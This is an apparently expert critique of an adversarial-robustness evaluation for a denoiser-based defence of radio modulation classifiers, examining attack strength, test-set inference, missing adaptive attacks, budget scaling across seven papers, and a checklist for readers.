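The defence borrows its method from Just image Transformers (JiT), an image generator. A neural network estimates the clean signal from the received one and passes the estimate to an ordinary classifier. In training, the network sees mixtures of a clean signal x and Gaussian noise n:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·n

The value t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean signal. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict x. The training data contains no attacked signals.

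In use, the receiver gives the network the incoming signal and a fixed "start time", which tells the network how clean to assume the signal is. A low start time removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. These are the accuracies in percent at an SNR of 10 dB, with an L-infinity budget of 0.100 for the attacks:

| Start time | No attack | PGD | MIM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
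| 0.700 | 37.69 | 38.97 | 39.40 | 32.33 |
| 0.775 | 48.76 | 43.50 | 40.53 | 40.27 |
| 0.850 | 70.00 | 42.30 | 34.60 | 46.73 |
| 0.900 | 80.39 | 37.89 | 29.50 | 49.30 |

The JiT paper uses 0.850 for its comparison with adversarial training. At that setting, robust accuracy is at most 34.60%, because MIM found harmful perturbations for the other 65.40% of signals. At a budget of 0.200, it is at most 22.83%. The true figures may be lower, since other attacks probably succeeded on some of the signals where MIM failed.

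AutoAttack is the strongest of the three attacks at a start time of 0.700 and the weakest at 0.850. AutoAttack results alone would suggest that robustness rises steadily with the start time, but under MIM it falls after 0.750. AutoAttack ran for only ten iterations, so the 46.73% is not a standard AutoAttack result.

The paper describes choosing the start time of 0.850 without attack information, but also describes the choice as a balance between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was measured with the same attacks later used in the comparison. This probably did not inflate the defence's results much, since accuracy under both PGD and MIM was higher at lower start times.

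### Signs of a weak evaluation

Accuracy under attack should not exceed accuracy without one. It does in 21 of the 315 cases in the full results, all at start times of 0.775 or below. The largest excess is 2.3 percentage points, for BIM at 0.700. At that setting, the denoiser damages clean signals so badly that the attack can barely reduce accuracy further.

Different test signals could also explain the excess. The paper doesn't give the test-set size, but readers can partly infer it from the percentages. With 3,000 signals, each signal counts for 0.033 percentage points, so a percentage rounded to two decimals must end in 0, 3 or 7. Of the 180 results for PGD, BIM, MIM and AutoAttack, 174 end in one of these digits. Most of the DeepFool results fit a test set of 2,400 signals, and the clean accuracies fit neither size. The evaluators therefore probably used different sets of signals for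 different tests. With 3,000 signals, the 95% interval is about ±1.8 points, so chance could explain most of the excesses.

Accuracy under PGD also falls slowly as the budget grows. Doubling the budget from 0.100 to 0.200 quadruples the perturbation's maximum power, but accuracy at a start time of 0.850 falls only from 42.30% to 37.10%. The largest budget tested is 0.200, far below the level at which accuracy would reach zero.

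The paper uses the number of iterations as the attack strength for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (C&W), with up to five for DeepFool and nine for C&W. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* does the same for C&W, with up to 20 iterations. However, both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, so stopping early leaves the search unfinished and does not simulate an attacker with less power.

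### Did the attacks include the denoiser?

The most important omission is that the text does not state whether the evaluators computed the perturbations through the denoiser or only on the classifier behind it. The DeepFool results suggest that they attacked the classifier alone.

DeepFool has no budget and continues until the label changes. If it had targeted the complete system, extra steps should have caused many more misclassifications. But at a start time of 0.850, accuracy fell only from 62.20% after one step to 60.12% after five. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Communication*, Hwang, Choi and Hwang ran DeepFool for 50 steps on a modified VT-CNN2 without a defence, and the model's accuracy fell from 54.02% to 10.80%.

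An attack on the classifier alone would explain the small effect. DeepFool stops just beyond the classifier's decision boundary, and the JiT evaluation extended the perturbation by only 0.01% to make sure the signal crossed it. Even if the denoiser changed the signals only slightly, it could move most of them back to the correct side.

The paper also attributes MIM's success to perturbations that transfer well between models. Transfer matters only if the perturbations were computed on a different model from the one tested. Neither clue is proof, but the authors could settle the question in one sentence.

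### Which of the JiT paper's conclusions survive

Two of the conclusions do not depend on how strong the attacks were. Training the denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training, and the denoiser classified more clean signals correctly than the adversarially trained model. The reported 10.20% gain in clean accuracy is relative, so the adversarially trained model scored about 63.5% and the difference is about 6.5 percentage points.

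The denoiser still substantially lowers accuracy on clean signals. The text and tables do not give the undefended classifier's accuracy, but the defended system scored 80.39% at a start time of 0.900, so the loss at 0.850 is probably at least 10 points.

The advantage under attack is less certain, and it shrinks under the most damaging attacks. Under five steps of DeepFool, the denoiser led adversarial training by 60.12% to 30.16%. Its smallest relative gain was 20.58% under PGD (6 or 7 percentage points, depending on the budget at which it occurred) and 4.09% under MIM (about 1 point). With 3,000 signals, a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

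If the attacks ignored the denoiser, the results support only the conclusion that the denoiser removes many perturbations computed by an attacker unaware of it. They do not support the paper's claim of an "inherent ability to defend across attack types", because an attacker who knew about the denoiser would use a different perturbation.

One experiment would settle most of this. The denoiser makes a single pass through a six-layer network, so an evaluator can calculate exact gradients through it. The evaluator would run APGD for at least 100 iterations on the denoiser and classifier together, first with cross-entropy and then with each of the 23 wrong labels as a target. Running the same attack on the adversarially trained model with the same signals would give a fair comparison. If the denoiser kept a clear lead in per-signal worst-case accuracy, the main claim would stand. If its accuracy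 fell close to zero, the experiment would show that the defence works only against uninformed attackers.

The computation is manageable. For 3,000 signals, 24 runs of 100 iterations take about 7 million gradient calculations. RadioML 2018.01A contains 98,304 signals at 10 dB. If the group's adversarial training attacked most of them with ten gradient steps in each of its 200 epochs, it took well over ten times as many gradient calculations as these runs would.

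### Seven papers side by side

The table compares the JiT evaluation with six other papers. Five date from 2025 or 2026, and the sixth, the neural-rejection paper by Zhang and colleagues, first appeared at a conference in 2021. The table covers a small sample and is not a survey, so it cannot show how common any practice is.

| Paper | Task | Attacks (iterations) | Budget | Budgets tested | Attack includes the defence? |
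|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT paper | AMC | PGD, BIM, MIM, AutoAttack (10); DeepFool (1–5); C&W (1–9); NES (50) | L-infinity, signal power not stated | 5 | Not stated |
| SHAP-AFT paper | AMC | FGSM (1); BIM, PGD (10); C&W (5–20) | L-infinity | 4 | No such attack described |
| Zhang and colleagues | AMC | Universal | PNR | Curve | Yes |
| Hwang and colleagues | AMC | FGSM (1); DeepFool (50); C&W (30) | L-infinity, inputs from 0 to 1 | 1 | Not stated for the denoiser |
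| Owfi and colleagues | AMC | FGSM, PGD, MIM, C&W, universal (not stated) | Not stated | Not stated | No, transfer only |
| Ma and colleagues | Fingerprinting | FGSM (1); PGD, universal (not stated) | PSR of the spectrogram | Curve | No defence tested |
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Wi-Fi sensing | APGD (100, 5 starts); transfer (30); universal (8 passes) | PSR of the channel estimates | 4, universal 1 | Yes, for adversarial training |

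Four of the papers test a defence that adds a denoiser, a detector or a rejection rule to the classifier. Of these, only Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack on the added part. In image recognition, by contrast, Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly every new defence paper in 2020 included some adaptive attack.

Code is also scarce in this sample. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes promise to release theirs, but the JiT paper and the papers by Hwang et al., Ma et al. and Owfi et al. contain no links to code.

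Two of the papers appear to disagree about denoising. Hwang and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reconstruct clean signals from attacked ones. Accuracy under FGSM was 17.48% with the autoencoder and 17.59% without it. They conclude that defences trained only to reproduce the waveform accurately are not enough for radio. The JiT denoiser also learns by minimising the squared error of its reconstruction, with extra weight on nearly clean inputs, yet its results look far better.

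The two results may not conflict. Hwang and colleagues averaged over all SNRs from −20 to 18 dB, used a different dataset, and found that their autoencoder hardly changed clean signals. The attacks may also have differed greatly in power.

### Trying to put the budgets on one scale

The JiT budgets range from 0.1 to 0.2, while Hwang and colleagues used 0.005. Their budget looks at least twenty times smaller, but the actual difference depends on how each group scaled its signals.

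Zhang and colleagues give enough information for a conversion. They set the L2 budget to

ε = √(PNR / (SNR + 1)) × average signal norm

with both ratios as plain numbers instead of decibels. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, the ratios are 10 and 1. The perturbation therefore has 1/11 of the received power, or −10.4 dB. Relative to the signal without its noise, the PSR is between −10.4 and −10.0 dB, depending on how far the dataset's SNR labels are wrong.

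For the other two papers, the answer depends on an assumption. In this table, the signals have unit mean power before any rescaling.

| Paper and budget | Assumed scaling | Maximum PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, PNR 0 dB | None needed | About −10 dB |
| JiT paper, 0.2 | No rescaling | −11.0 dB |
| JiT paper, 0.2 | Range of −3 to 3 rescaled to 0 to 1 | +4.6 dB |
| Hwang and colleagues, 0.005 | Range of −3 to 3 rescaled to 0 to 1 | −27.4 dB |
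| Hwang and colleagues, 0.005 | Range of −10 to 10 rescaled to 0 to 1 | −17.0 dB |

The conversion for the JiT paper cannot be completed because the paper does not give the mean power of the signals that enter the classifier. Its general definition of an attack limits inputs to between 0 and 1, but its description of the experiments does not mention rescaling. Hwang and colleagues state that they rescaled their inputs to that range, but they do not report the original minimum and maximum. If a few extreme samples stretched the original range to ±10, their budget of 0.005 would equal a JiT budget of 0.1 on signals with unit power.

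The interpretation of the JiT results also depends on the missing signal power. At −11 dB, an accuracy of 22.83% under MIM could reflect some real robustness. At +4.6 dB, an attacker would have enough power to replace most signals with one from another class, so the same accuracy would mean that the search had failed.

Knowing the signal power would let us compare the attackers' power on a common PSR scale, but we still could not rank the JiT defence against neural rejection because the tasks differ. The JiT attacks fit a perturbation to each signal, and the classifier distinguishes 24 modulations. Zhang and colleagues used one perturbation for all signals. Their system distinguishes 11 modulations and can reject a signal instead of classifying it.

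### Questions for a ten-minute reading

These questions start with the ones most likely to change how a reader interprets the main result.

1. **Did the attack go through the whole system?** Look in the attack settings for gradients computed through every filter, denoiser and detector. If the paper does not mention this, treat the result as accuracy against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

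2. **What is the lowest accuracy at the claimed budget?** Check every attack in the results, including any that the abstract leaves out. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than the lowest figure, provided the attacks used the same signals.

3. **How strong is the perturbation compared with the signal?** Look for a PSR, or for a norm together with the signal's power and length. Without these, the paper can compare its own models, but readers cannot compare its results with those of other papers.

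4. **Did the search finish?** Look for accuracy at increasing numbers of iterations. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, 30 steps of C&W left the undefended network with 29.41% accuracy, while DeepFool left 10.80%. Neither attack had a fixed budget, so the C&W search had clearly missed many successful perturbations.

5. **Do any results contradict each other?** Compare accuracy with and without an attack, at small and large budgets, and under one-step and iterative attacks. A contradiction may come from different test signals, but the paper should explain it.

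6. **How large is the gain in percentage points?** Calculate it from the two accuracies. Hwang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 83% from adversarial training, but their FGSM accuracies of 17.59% and 33.47% give 90%, or 15.9 points. Check how much clean accuracy the defence costs as well.

7. **Could chance explain the difference?** Find the number of test signals and whether both models faced the same ones. With 1,000 signals, a gap of two or three points between separately tested models is weak evidence.

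8. **Does the conclusion go further than the test?** Owfi and colleagues combined five attack methods with 11 substitute networks, trained on 50 of the 55 pairs and tested on the other five. They call the test attacks completely unseen. But each method belongs to 11 pairs, so leaving out five pairs cannot exclude any method from training. The test shows how well the model handles new pairings and new data, not new kinds of attack.
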